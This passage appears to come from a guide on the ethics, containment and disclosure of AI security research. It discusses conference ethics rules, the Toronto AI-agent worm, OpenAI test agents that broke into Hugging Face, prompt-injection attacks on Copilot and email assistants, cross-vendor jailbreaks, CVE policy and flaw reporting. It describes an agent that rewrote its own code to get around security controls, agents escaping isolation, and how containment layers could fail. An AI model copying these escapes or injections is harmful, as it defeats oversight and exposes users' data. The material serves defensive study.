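For a worm, it matters that the decision to run the experiment is separate from the decision to publish it. The experiment could harm a hospital that runs unpatched software if the worm escaped, and publication could harm it if criminals copied the design. Sealing the test network reduces only the first risk, so a team could have good reason to run an experiment but not to publish it in full.

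USENIX also told authors that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research, and that following an earlier paper's procedure is not a sufficient defence. USENIX considered it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway and then document how others might avoid it. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) can help authors with this kind of analysis.

The other three leading conferences asked for less in 2026: the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (ACM CCS), and the NDSS Symposium. ACM CCS set out its rules in its *Call for Papers*.

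| Conference | Ethics section in 2026 | Other requirements and checks |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required in every paper | Stakeholder analysis, or a justified alternative; the chairs may reject a paper without review if the section is missing or inadequate |
| IEEE S&P | Required in every paper, but may read "None" | A research ethics committee checks papers that reviewers flag and may suggest rejection |
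| ACM CCS | Required if the paper raises ethical concerns | Authors weigh risks against benefits; the conference follows USENIX's 2026 policy for detailed guidance |
| NDSS | Optional | Authors must address possible harms from both doing and publishing the research; an ethics review board checks flagged papers |

The conferences broadly agree that approval from a university board does not by itself establish that research is ethical. ACM CCS considers approval neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient, and the NDSS Symposium warns that a formal exemption from board review may not be enough.

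They differ more on which papers need an ethics section. ACM CCS lists human subjects, user data and the analysis of real-world flaws as examples of work that raises concerns. A worm tested on virtual machines with planted flaws does not clearly fit any of these, but ACM CCS tells authors to include the section if they are in doubt.

Some security conferences have changed their ethics rules for 2027. USENIX no longer requires the ethics appendix but strongly encourages one. The organisers expect established kinds of research to need little ethical analysis and want to save the effort for work with new or substantial risks. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has made its rules more specific, asking authors who develop new modes of attack to discuss in detail whether and how people could use them for harm. The NDSS Symposium has kept its ethics rules.

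Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) analysed the policies of the top four conferences and interviewed 20 security researchers. Some interviewees found the rules complex, inconsistent between conferences and prone to change from year to year. Several warned that too much regulation would encourage authors to merely comply, by asking a language model to write the ethics section. USENIX's change for 2027 may reduce that problem, but it also relies on authors to recognise when their work is unusually risky.

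A more basic weakness is that reviewers see a paper after the experiment is over, so they can reject it but cannot stop a worm from escaping. They may not be able to delay publication either, because authors can usually post a preprint while a conference reviews their paper. The Toronto team released its preprint while the work was under peer review.

### The Toronto project

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) puts its ethics statement before the introduction and cites USENIX's 2026 rules as an example of the standards the researchers followed.

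#### Whom the team consulted

In a public Q&A, Guan and colleagues say they sought advice through a University of Toronto process involving its research and information security offices. They say they also told Canadian national science, security and defence bodies about the threat, but they do not name the agencies.

Guan and colleagues say the conversations influenced both the containment strategy and the decisions about publication. The team also asked university officials to help defend its equipment, because someone might try to steal the worm. The researchers found that the university had to design new procedures for such work.

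This was much more consultation than an ethics board would have required. But the ethics statement describes advice and notification, and does not mention an outside body that approved the experiment before it began or had the power to refuse it. Canada's defence research agency was a partner in one of the grants that funded the work. Since the team did not name the government bodies it consulted, outsiders cannot tell whether any of the advice came from a funder.

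The statement also falls short of the USENIX model by giving a single conclusion, that the benefits of "conducting and publishing" the research outweigh the risks. USENIX asks authors to justify the two decisions separately. Most of the statement's reasons, such as informing the public and helping others develop defences, are reasons to publish, and they support running the experiment only if the containment was good enough.

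#### What the team chose not to build

The researchers left out improvements that would have helped the worm hide, except those needed to show that the threat was credible. The worm did not encrypt its communications, erase its traces or disguise its use of the computers it had taken over. If it found passwords for commercial AI services or cloud computing accounts on infected machines, it did not use them.

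These choices made the worm less useful to a thief. They probably also made the experiment safer, since an escaped worm that left obvious traces would be easier to find. The protection is limited, because a capable attacker could add the missing features. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a future attacker could use the same reasoning abilities to avoid detection.

Because the researchers left out concealment, they also could not measure how well a stealthy worm would evade defenders. That was a reasonable tradeoff, since their main question was whether an AI-driven worm could spread at all.

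#### Where the barriers were

Containment means the technical barriers that keep an experiment from affecting outside systems. The Toronto team built its containment on the principle that the barriers must be out of the agent's reach.

Several times during the experiment, after failing to attack a machine or copy itself, the worm rewrote parts of its own code. Some of the changes got around security controls on the machine where it was running. Nobody had instructed it to do this. A safeguard in the worm's code, such as a rule against leaving the test network, would have given little protection because the worm could have removed it. The same applies to any security program on a machine the worm controls.

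The team ran the worm only inside virtual machines and put the barriers outside them, on the physical computers that hosted the virtual machines and on supporting servers. There were four layers:

- A filter blocked all traffic leaving the virtual machines unless the team had specifically allowed it.
- A server imitated the internet by supplying stored copies of software the worm might want to download.
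- Further blocks stopped the laboratory's own servers from connecting to the outside, so that the worm could not use the imitation internet as a way out.
- A cryptographic check stopped anyone from accidentally launching the worm outside the test environment.

Other programs continuously checked that the barriers were working and restored any settings that had changed.

The layers protect against different failures. The last one, for example, deals mainly with human error. But they all depend on the host computers or the servers that support them, so a worm that broke out of its virtual machine and took over the host might be able to disable several layers at once. Guan and colleagues suggest specially built virtualisation software as one way to strengthen the boundary between the virtual machine and the host.

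They report that their precautions were sufficient for this worm, but they expect more capable models to need additional layers of protection. The result is reassuring about one fairly small model on one network, but it does not show that the same precautions would contain a stronger model.

#### A proposal for separate review

Guan and colleagues recommend that other experts review the containment plan separately from the scientific paper. They want minimum requirements for network isolation, monitoring and a way to shut the experiment down.

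Reviewing containment separately from scientific merit makes sense because the two reviews need different skills. A reviewer who can judge whether an experiment supports its conclusions may know little about securing virtual machines. A reviewer impressed by the results may also be tempted to overlook poor containment.

The proposal doesn't specify who would do the review or when. To prevent an accident, the review would have to happen before the experiment, when there is no paper to submit and no conference involved. In biology, university biosafety committees already review certain experiments with genetically modified organisms before work starts. A similar committee for malware would need members from outside the project and the authority to reject experiments. Its reviews would slow research down, so it would make sense to limit them to attacks that can spread or act without human direction.

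### The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

A supposedly isolated test can reach real systems. In July 2026, some AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

The Toronto worm used a small model published in 2025, so the university's barriers may have faced a much easier test than the company's and were not necessarily better. One incident doesn't show how often isolated tests leak, but it does show that a well-funded laboratory can wrongly believe its agents are isolated. Reviewers should therefore ask what researchers mean by "isolated".

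A containment plan for a test with many agents also has to cover what they can do together, because a barrier that would stop one agent may not stop many that share what they have learned. According to Guan and colleagues, copies of the Toronto worm shared stolen passwords, so one copy could get into a machine with a password another had found.

The computers that score an evaluation also need protection, because an agent trying to get a good score could gain by tampering with them, even if nobody has told it to attack anything outside the test. Under the Toronto principle, agents should not be able to access those computers or their settings.

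### Questions for a containment plan

A reviewer can judge whether a team can contain an attack without knowing every detail of it. The questions below follow from the Toronto experiment, the OpenAI incident and the Morris worm.

| Question | Answer that should stop the experiment |
|---|---|
| Would a smaller or weaker attack provide the same evidence? | The team has not considered one, or wants to add a dangerous feature that its research question does not require |
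| If the agent took over every machine in the test, what would still hold it in? | Nothing, or only software running on those machines |
| What connections lead out of the test environment? | The team cannot list them all, or the agent could change the controls on one of them |
| Can agents communicate in ways the team did not intend? | Nobody has checked |
| Who has tried to break through the barriers? | Only the people who built them |
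| Who will be watching, and how can they stop the experiment? | Nobody will be watching for part of the time, or stopping it depends on the agent's own code |
| Who can obtain a copy of the attack? | The team does not know, or keeps the code where people outside the project can reach it |
| If the attack escapes, whom will the team warn, and how? | There is no plan, or the warning depends on a network that the attack could disable |

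Reviewers should ask about connections with particular care when the agent uses a language model on a company's servers. The Toronto team ran its model on its own equipment and could close every route to the internet. A team that uses a commercial model has to leave one route open, and reviewers should ask what else could travel along it. For a prompt worm, the most dangerous connection may be an ordinary email or chat account, because one message to a real person's assistant could carry the worm out of the test.

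Testing the barriers can be risky too, since a realistic test requires an agent at least as capable as the one in the experiment. The team can reduce this risk by first running the test on equipment with no physical connection to any outside network. If the agent gets past a barrier there, the team can fix the problem before connecting anything.

Approval should also expire when the experiment changes. A plan that was adequate for one small model may be inadequate once the team switches to a stronger model, gives the agent new tools or runs many more copies. After any of these changes, the reviewer should reassess the plan before the next run.

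## Working out what kind of flaw was found and who can fix it

A researcher with a working attack has to decide whom to tell and how long to wait before publishing. The answers depend on what the attack exploits. Not every attack on an AI system has a fixer, a fix and a way to distribute it, as disclosure norms assume. The findings fall roughly into four kinds:

- bugs in one product, which its vendor can patch
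- weaknesses of a whole class of systems, where a vendor can block the reported attack but not all its variants
- model weaknesses that transfer between developers, so that one attack works on several companies' models
- demonstrated capabilities, such as malware that runs on an open-weight model, for which no vendor is responsible

### A bug in one product

In January 2025 the security company Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can search an organisation's emails and documents. In the attack, which Aim named EchoLeak, an attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. In Aim's test, Copilot followed the instructions, looked up private data and put it into a web request that the attacker could read. The employee did not have to click on anything.

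All the usual assumptions held. Microsoft ran the service and could close the data's exit route for every customer at once. Information Security Buzz dates the repair to May 2025. Microsoft announced the flaw in June and told customers they did not need to do anything, as SecurityWeek reported. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

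Waiting until June had a clear purpose, because the method no longer worked by then. If Aim had published in February, attackers would have learned a working method, and customers could have done little to protect themselves.

### A weakness of a whole class

EchoLeak was also one example of a problem that Microsoft could not remove. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. All of them relied on prompt injection. A language model treats every instruction as legitimate and often cannot tell which are malicious, according to *CWE 1427*, a catalogue entry republished by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

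In October 2025, five months after Microsoft repaired EchoLeak, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported another way to make Copilot leak data. He describes the work in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*. In one test, a user opened a shared Word document containing hidden instructions and greeted Copilot, which then found one of the user's emails and sent its contents to an outside server. Rehberger also used hidden instructions to alter Copilot's long-term memory so that Copilot kept leaking secrets in later conversations.

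Microsoft assigned these findings CVE-2026-24299 and fixed them, but the fixes were not equally strong. In March 2026 it closed the route that carried data to the outside server, which should stop that leak however an attacker words the instructions. It had reported the memory attacks fixed in December, but Rehberger thinks that fix probably consisted of training the model to resist them and blocking suspicious content. An attacker might get around both defenses with different wording.

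Rehberger argues that prompt injection has no fix that works every time, and that vendors should instead limit what an assistant can do if an attacker takes it over. That work is never quite finished, because new features can open new routes for attack. In late 2025, for example, Microsoft let the consumer version of Copilot control its Edge browser, and Rehberger used this to send out a user's stored memories. Microsoft likewise made repeated partial fixes to Copilot for Word after Måløy's report.

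When a product has a weakness like this, its vendor can dependably fix only the reported example. A researcher who waited for a complete repair might never publish. It makes more sense to give the vendor time to block the example and limit the damage from variants, then warn makers of similar products.

### A model weakness that transfers between developers

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer has tried to prevent, such as instructions for making a weapon. The CERT Coordination Center's note *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) describes one jailbreak that worked on eight AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and another that worked on seven. An attacker could use almost the same wording on each service.

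Each developer could change only its own service. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls for a system that distributes reports to everyone a flaw may affect. A researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed, and may not realize it without testing the attack on their systems too.

Even with an experienced coordinator, the developers had unequal warning. CERT/CC published its note on 25 April. It had notified five developers 50 days earlier (6 March), Meta 38 days earlier (18 March) and X 17 days earlier (8 April). Microsoft's Copilot was among the affected services, but the note does not list Microsoft among the notified vendors.

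According to the note, various vendors had changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. But it includes a statement from only one company, DeepSeek, which called the finding a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural flaw. The note lists the status of the other six vendors as unknown, so readers cannot tell which services were still vulnerable.

People disagree about how fixable jailbreaks are. Google says fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. But they also cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of jailbreaks in two of four leading models, each of which worked for many kinds of harmful request. A researcher can reasonably expect a developer to block a reported jailbreak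 quickly, but not to prevent the next one.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the confidentiality agreements in some companies' reward programmes leave it unclear whether a researcher may tell other developers about a flaw. So it is worth checking whether an attack also works on other developers' systems before signing.

### A capability with no responsible vendor

Most of the flaws that the Toronto worm exploited already had known fixes, such as installing a patch or changing a default password. The new finding was that the worm could choose which flaws to exploit without human direction, and no vendor can patch that ability.

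The model's developer could train its next version to refuse such work, but it cannot change the copies people have already downloaded. The people who can reduce the danger are spread across thousands of organisations. Administrators can install patches and divide their networks, security companies can learn to recognise this kind of attack, and governments can warn both groups.

A disclosure deadline has little meaning here because there is no repair to wait for. A delay can still help if the people warned early can use the warning for something specific, such as testing their detection software against the worm's behaviour. Otherwise, the delay only keeps the idea from attackers until they think of it themselves.

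### How the CVE programme treats AI flaws

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each software flaw its own number, so that researchers, vendors and customers can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. EchoLeak, for example, is CVE-2025-32711. Several hundred approved organisations assign the numbers, many of them vendors numbering flaws in their own products.

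The CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect in August 2026, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems. An organisation may not base its decision to assign a CVE number solely on whether the product uses AI or runs in the cloud.

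#### Why EchoLeak and the Copilot chain received numbers

Both findings easily fit the definition because each involved a particular product that leaked private data to an outsider. Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

Customers had nothing to install, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* lists the flaw as affecting only a hosted service. Another company might not have given it a catalogue number. OpenAI (2025), for example, generally assigns no numbers to flaws on its own servers. A few months after EchoLeak, researchers reported ShadowLeak, a similar attack that made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool send out data from a user's inbox. Under the policy OpenAI published later that year, a flaw like ShadowLeak would usually get no number.

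If a flaw is already public and the vendor declines to give it a CVE number or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body in the CVE programme must decide whether the flaw qualifies for one.

#### Why most jailbreaks do not

OpenAI's policy explicitly excludes jailbreaks. The CVE rules do not mention them, but normally exclude ways of getting past "inherently imperfect detection", which describes the filters that AI companies use to catch harmful requests. The rules make an exception if a protection is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific flaw. Many jailbreaks also don't expose anyone else's data, since the person who writes the prompt receives the forbidden answer.

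NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues more broadly against assigning CVE numbers to flaws in models. If a website passes a visitor's text to its database unchecked, the flaw is in the website, even though the database carries out the harmful command. NVIDIA thinks an application that gives people unchecked access to a model is at fault in the same way. It also argues that a CVE number for a weakness that all models share would not help anyone fix a particular model. It allows a possible exception for a model that someone deliberately poisoned during training, because users could identify and replace that model.

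This is a good argument against numbering every weakness of a downloadable model. It is less convincing for jailbreaks of ChatGPT or Claude, which are applications as well as models, and whose developers can add filters. The rule about imperfect detection better explains why those jailbreaks are excluded.

A finding can be harmful even if it has no CVE number. CERT/CC's note on the two jailbreaks lists no CVE numbers and rates them as low severity on their own. But in 2025 Barton-Cooper found a jailbreak that produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, which could do far more harm than many bugs that have CVE numbers.

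#### Uneven records

A companion catalogue, Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), numbers types of weakness instead of individual flaws. Prompt injection is CWE-1427. In November 2026 CIRCL listed 29 vulnerabilities under it. In one of them, a chat assistant revealed its hidden instructions, a milder flaw than many jailbreaks that have no number. The list is also incomplete, since Microsoft filed EchoLeak under a broader category of injection flaws. The count is therefore not a reliable measure of how common prompt injection is.

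In October 2025 a working group showed the CVE Board (2025) a draft of more detailed guidance on when AI flaws should receive CVE numbers, and stressed that most problems arise in applications, not models. Much of the programme's AI work in 2026 has dealt with a different problem, the large number of ordinary software flaws that people now find using AI. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on this in July.

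According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC now receives reports through FLARE-AI, a reporting tool released in July 2026, and its staff can contact every affected developer, publish a note and assign CVE numbers. This coordination is most useful for weaknesses that transfer between models, because a researcher who finds one in a single model may not know which other developers are affected.

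### Who was responsible for Morris II?

Cohen and colleagues reported Morris II to OpenAI and Google, whose models they had used in their first tests. They thought the worm exploited bad design in the applications built around the models, not a vulnerability in the models themselves, so they did not consider either company responsible.

The worm researchers had a good case that the flaw was in the application's design. The email assistant mixed strangers' messages with private ones, gave both to the model, and put the model's output into outgoing mail. An application's maker can change any of those steps or add a detector such as Virtual Donkey. Microsoft closed the outgoing route in Copilot, but the maker of an email assistant can't do that because the assistant has to send mail.

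The models still mattered, since Morris II survived repeated copying better with some than with others. Application makers were in the best position to stop the worm, but model developers could have made it less reliable.

The CVE rules contain a useful test for dividing responsibility when a product is vulnerable because of how it uses another product. If the other product can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely has its own flaw. If it cannot, there is a single shared flaw. Zha and Wang's defence suggests that developers can build fairly safe assistants on existing models, although the assistants may be somewhat less useful. On that reading, responsibility lies mainly with the application makers, as Cohen and colleagues thought.

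The team should therefore have told companies that sold email assistants with access to stored mail. Google, which builds AI features into Gmail as well as making models, was a sensible recipient, and so was Microsoft. The team also needed to tell the maintainers of open-source toolkits for building such assistants, because a safer default in a toolkit could protect many applications. CERT/CC could have helped the team find others to notify.

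The researchers had tested only an assistant they built themselves, so they could not tell any company that its product was vulnerable. A vendor could easily have dismissed the warning as theoretical. The CVE rules also advise against assigning CVE numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. A small test on a commercial assistant, using only the researchers' own accounts, could have produced a report that a particular vendor had to answer, rather than a general warning about design.

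### Choosing a disclosure route

Some findings need more than one kind of disclosure. Rehberger's work on Copilot, for example, warranted both a private report to Microsoft about the specific leaks and a public warning about the design that allowed them.

| Finding | Whom to tell first | Possible fix | Purpose of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in one product | The product's vendor | A patch, or a change to the hosted service | To let the vendor repair the flaw before attackers learn of it |
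| Weakness of a whole class | The vendor of each product tested, then makers of similar products and toolkits | Blocking the reported attack and limiting what the system can do | To let vendors reduce the damage, since a complete fix may never come |
| Model weakness that transfers | Every developer known to be affected, through a coordinator if possible | Separate changes by each developer | To give all of them time to respond before any details come out |
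| Capability with no responsible vendor | Government security agencies, security companies and others who can prepare defences | No single fix; better patching, detection and network barriers | To let defenders finish specific preparations; without any, waiting achieves little |

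## Reporting the finding to those who can act on it

A useful report lets its recipient reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and pass it to the right engineers. With AI systems, the recipient often can't reproduce the flaw, because the same attack on the same product may work once and fail a few hours later.

### What a report should contain

In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks for the details most software companies want: the type and severity of the flaw, its location, steps to reproduce it, evidence such as screenshots, the likely impact and any suggested fix. It also asks that each report cover only one flaw.

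*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, including staff at the large AI developers. The developers stressed that a report needs to give more than the model's name. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people reach it through Anthropic's website, its API or other companies' products. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box, so researchers have to volunteer these details.

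| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| System | Product, model, version and settings; how the tester reached it; the country, since local law may affect the response |
| Date | When each test took place, with the conversation's ID number if the product provides one |
| Conditions | What the attacker must control, what the victim must do, and which tools and permissions the AI system had |
| Evidence | The exact inputs and full outputs, sent privately |
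| Success rate | The number of attempts, the number of successes and the definition of success |
| Severity | What an attacker would gain, and at whose expense |
| Other systems | Where else the attack works, and who else has received the report |
| Publication | The planned date, and anything already public |

Recipients of reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the reporter's publication plans to decide which reports to handle first. But only two of the 12 reporting forms, CERT's and the one for Google's reward programme, asked about those plans.

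### Randomness and silent updates

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that it fails in all of *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An engineer who tries an attack with a 20% success rate three times has a 51% chance of seeing it fail every time. With ten attempts, the chance is still 11%.

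In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel recommend stating how often the bad output appears. The number of attempts matters as much as the percentage. One success in five attempts and ten in fifty are both 20%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 1% to 72% in the first case and 10% to 34% in the second.

Updates can also make a reported attack hard to reproduce. A researcher and a software company can both install version 4.2 of a program and see the same bug years later, but a hosted model runs on the developer's servers, and the developer can change the model, its hidden instructions or its filters without changing the product's name. If the attack then fails when an engineer tries it, the cause may be chance, an update that blocked the attack, or a necessary condition missing from the report.

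Exact dates and records of the original conversations help to distinguish between these explanations. Microsoft asks people reporting flaws in 365 Copilot to include the conversation's ID, which they get by typing a short command in the chat. It pays only for flaws that someone can reproduce on the latest version, so it makes sense to rerun the attack just before sending the report.

### How many companies accept reports about AI flaws

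Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products, chosen from lists by the market research firm Gartner. They searched company websites, the wider web and the platforms that host bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws). They found no way to report any kind of flaw at 96 of the companies (36%). Another 40% ran bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 8% only gave a contact address or similar channel.

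Just 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Model developers did best, since about half mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms.

Companies that did mention AI flaws were much readier to accept some kinds than others:

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
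| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The numbers are small, and the figure for jailbreaks is based on 11 mentions. But the pattern is plausible, because companies mostly accept flaws that break a familiar security rule, such as keeping customers' data separate. The most common reasons for excluding a flaw were that it had no demonstrable security impact (eight companies) or that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five cited the difficulty of reproducing such flaws.

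Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session. That reasoning fails for a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon, because the weapon could harm other people.

Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three profiles:

- **Proactive** (46 companies, 17%). Their policies explain how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encouraged such reports and gave detailed guidance. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, added AI products or flaws to their existing lists. Eight, including OpenAI, kept AI issues out of their bounties but offered another channel.
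- **Silent** (115 companies, 44%). They accept reports, but their policies do not mention AI flaws.
- **Restrictive** (103 companies, 39%). They reject reports about AI flaws or have no reporting channel.

"Restrictive" is a harsh label, since most of the companies it describes simply had no channel for AI reports. Only seven of the 103 explicitly refused them, and one of those, the bank Nubank, called its refusal temporary. A serious finding is worth reporting even if a company's policy does not mention AI reports. The code editor Cursor had such a policy, yet it had fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run their own code.

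#### Comparison with incidents and research

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports about such problems.

The academic papers they examined, from four leading security conferences, matched the policies more closely. (The number of papers is 260 in the study's abstract and 359 in its methods section.) More than half dealt with technical attacks such as extracting a model, corrupting its training data or making small changes to its inputs that cause errors. Companies were slow to take up some of this research. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company said it would accept reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

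The mismatch with incidents is weaker evidence than the counts of policies. The database depends on news coverage and public submissions, so it is more likely to include an offensive chatbot answer than a security flaw that a company quietly fixed. A company may also deal with harmful output through staff and systems that its disclosure policy doesn't mention.

### What the large developers accept now

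Piao and colleagues collected policies up to August 2025. Since then OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have widened or reorganised what their bounties pay for, but the public bounties still mostly exclude jailbreaks.

OpenAI has changed the most. In March 2026 it opened a Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026), which pays for reports of prompt injections that hijack another person's agent or steal their data. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI occasionally runs private programmes for jailbreaks that involve particular dangers, such as biological weapons.

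The 50% rule saves OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it is a poor test for a worm. Morris II succeeded in about 20% of replies and could still spread, because a busy office worker sends dozens of emails a day. A researcher with a finding like that should report the expected number of new infections as well as the success rate. OpenAI considers some other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix.

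Google opened a separate reward programme for AI in October 2025. Its staff admitted that the scope of the earlier rewards "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Press reports disagreed about the new scope too. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that it excluded prompt injections and jailbreaks, while TechRadar listed prompt injections among the flaws it covered. Google probably pays for what an injection does to a victim, such as changing the victim's account, and not for the injection alone. It still encourages people to report the flaws it does not pay for.

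Microsoft makes this principle explicit in its severity ratings. A prompt injection is critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data without any action by that user, and important if the user has to click on something. Harmful content gets no severity rating. Microsoft decides only whether to investigate it, based on how detailed the answer is and how easily someone could find the information elsewhere.

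In December 2025, Microsoft also began paying for reports of critical flaws that affect its online services, even if another company or an open-source project wrote the flawed code (Microsoft, 2025). This helps with AI products, which often combine code from several suppliers.

The May 2026 version of Anthropic's public bounty rules excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Researchers can apply to join a separate programme for jailbreaks of Anthropic's safety filters. Anthropic also has a public form for jailbreaks that reliably extract information about biological threats. Other jailbreaks are reported by email, but Anthropic's disclosure policy and its bounty rules give different addresses.

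### One jailbreak reported to three companies

In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) described reporting a jailbreak to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with very different results.

In April 2026 and again on 20 May, Rivasseau wrote to the mailbox named in Anthropic's disclosure policy, but received no meaningful feedback and found no other channel for reporting jailbreaks. Rivasseau then emailed Anthropic researchers whose addresses appeared on their papers. One answered, took a detailed report and promised to pass it to the relevant teams. Google did not reply to two reports sent through Gemini's built-in reporting tool.

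Reporting worked best at OpenAI. Rivasseau used the company's content-report form on 20 May and heard back within days. The support staff received a full transcript and an explanation, and passed them to the teams responsible.

One person reported the same jailbreak to all three companies, so the quality of the finding probably does not explain the different results, but the reporting channels may. A tool built into a chatbot mostly collects complaints from ordinary users, and a report sent through Google's bug-hunting site might have fared better. But a researcher new to reporting could easily choose the built-in tool too.

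Replies also did not show which companies would make changes. By 5 June the Gemini model was giving shorter and less harmful answers to the jailbreak, though Google had never responded. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a restriction that Rivasseau had recommended, which made the jailbreak unlikely to work in its existing form. Rivasseau hoped the report had contributed but could not tell. OpenAI, the most responsive company, is the only one for which Rivasseau describes no later change.

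Some researchers do not report jailbreaks at all. *ADVERSA* tested models from the same three companies, and its author told none of them before publication because the general techniques were already well known (*ADVERSA* (2026)). The author still withheld the exact prompts because they could help attackers. Those prompts would also help the companies block the attack, so the author had a good reason to send them.

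A researcher who gets no answer can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which sets timelines for reports from January 2027, Anthropic will aim to involve an outside coordinator if it reports a flaw in other people's software and the maintainer has not responded within 15 days.

### Proposals for a shared system

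Experiences like Rivasseau's were already common enough in 2025 that Longpre and colleagues, a group of 34 authors from security, machine learning, law and policy, proposed a new system. They recommended that researchers use a standard report and follow agreed rules for testing. They wanted developers to run disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws, including safety problems, and to promise not to take action against researchers who follow the rules (a "safe harbour"). They also proposed a shared body to pass reports to everyone a flaw affects.

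Longpre and Appel call this body a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would send each report to the relevant model developers, app makers, hosting services and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would also set the date for public disclosure and handle requests for more time.

#### What people have adopted

The standard report has made the most progress. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that grew out of the survey of 12 systems, has up to 30 questions, six of them required. One existing form has 53 fields and another has seven. The tool suggests recipients based on the answers, and the researcher can send one report to several developers, agencies and databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on its design, and several of the organisations involved have committed to receiving reports through it.

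Nobody has yet shown that the tool gets flaws fixed faster. Its builders tested early versions by asking security researchers to report real flaws they had found. These tests identified confusing questions but did not cover what happens after a report is submitted. The builders leave the tool's effect on reporting rates and response times to future work.

Developers have only partly broadened their programmes, which still exclude jailbreaks. No single body acts as the coordination centre. FLARE-AI delivers reports and CERT/CC can coordinate a response, but neither can make a developer take part. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic still asks researchers to send a separate report to each affected company.

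#### Objections

A shared channel could give attackers one place to steal reports of many unfixed flaws. FLARE-AI reduces this danger by keeping no central copy of the reports. But the recipients keep copies, so each additional recipient could be another source of a leak. A researcher who finds a dangerous jailbreak should probably report it first to only the affected developers and one coordinator, and to the databases later.

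Easier reporting may also overwhelm the people who read the reports, particularly now that AI can write them. Anthropic's bounty rules require a working proof of concept and let the company close AI-written reports that are false or merely theoretical. When Anthropic reports flaws to others, a human researcher confirms each finding, and the company tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings. These are good rules for individual researchers too.

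OpenAI has objected to the broad scope, telling bounty hunters that model safety issues do not suit a bounty because they are not separate bugs that someone can fix directly. This is a reasonable argument against paying for every jailbreak but a much weaker one against reading the reports, since a developer can use them to improve its filters even if no single fix solves the problem.

The FLARE-AI team acknowledges two further difficulties. People disagree about what an AI system should do, so they will disagree about what counts as a flaw. And large companies can connect their systems to a shared channel more easily than small companies can.

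### Legal exposure

A developer's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and the developer could interpret these bans to cover ordinary security testing. Safe harbours are meant to remove this risk. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, but in only 18% of those that did not.

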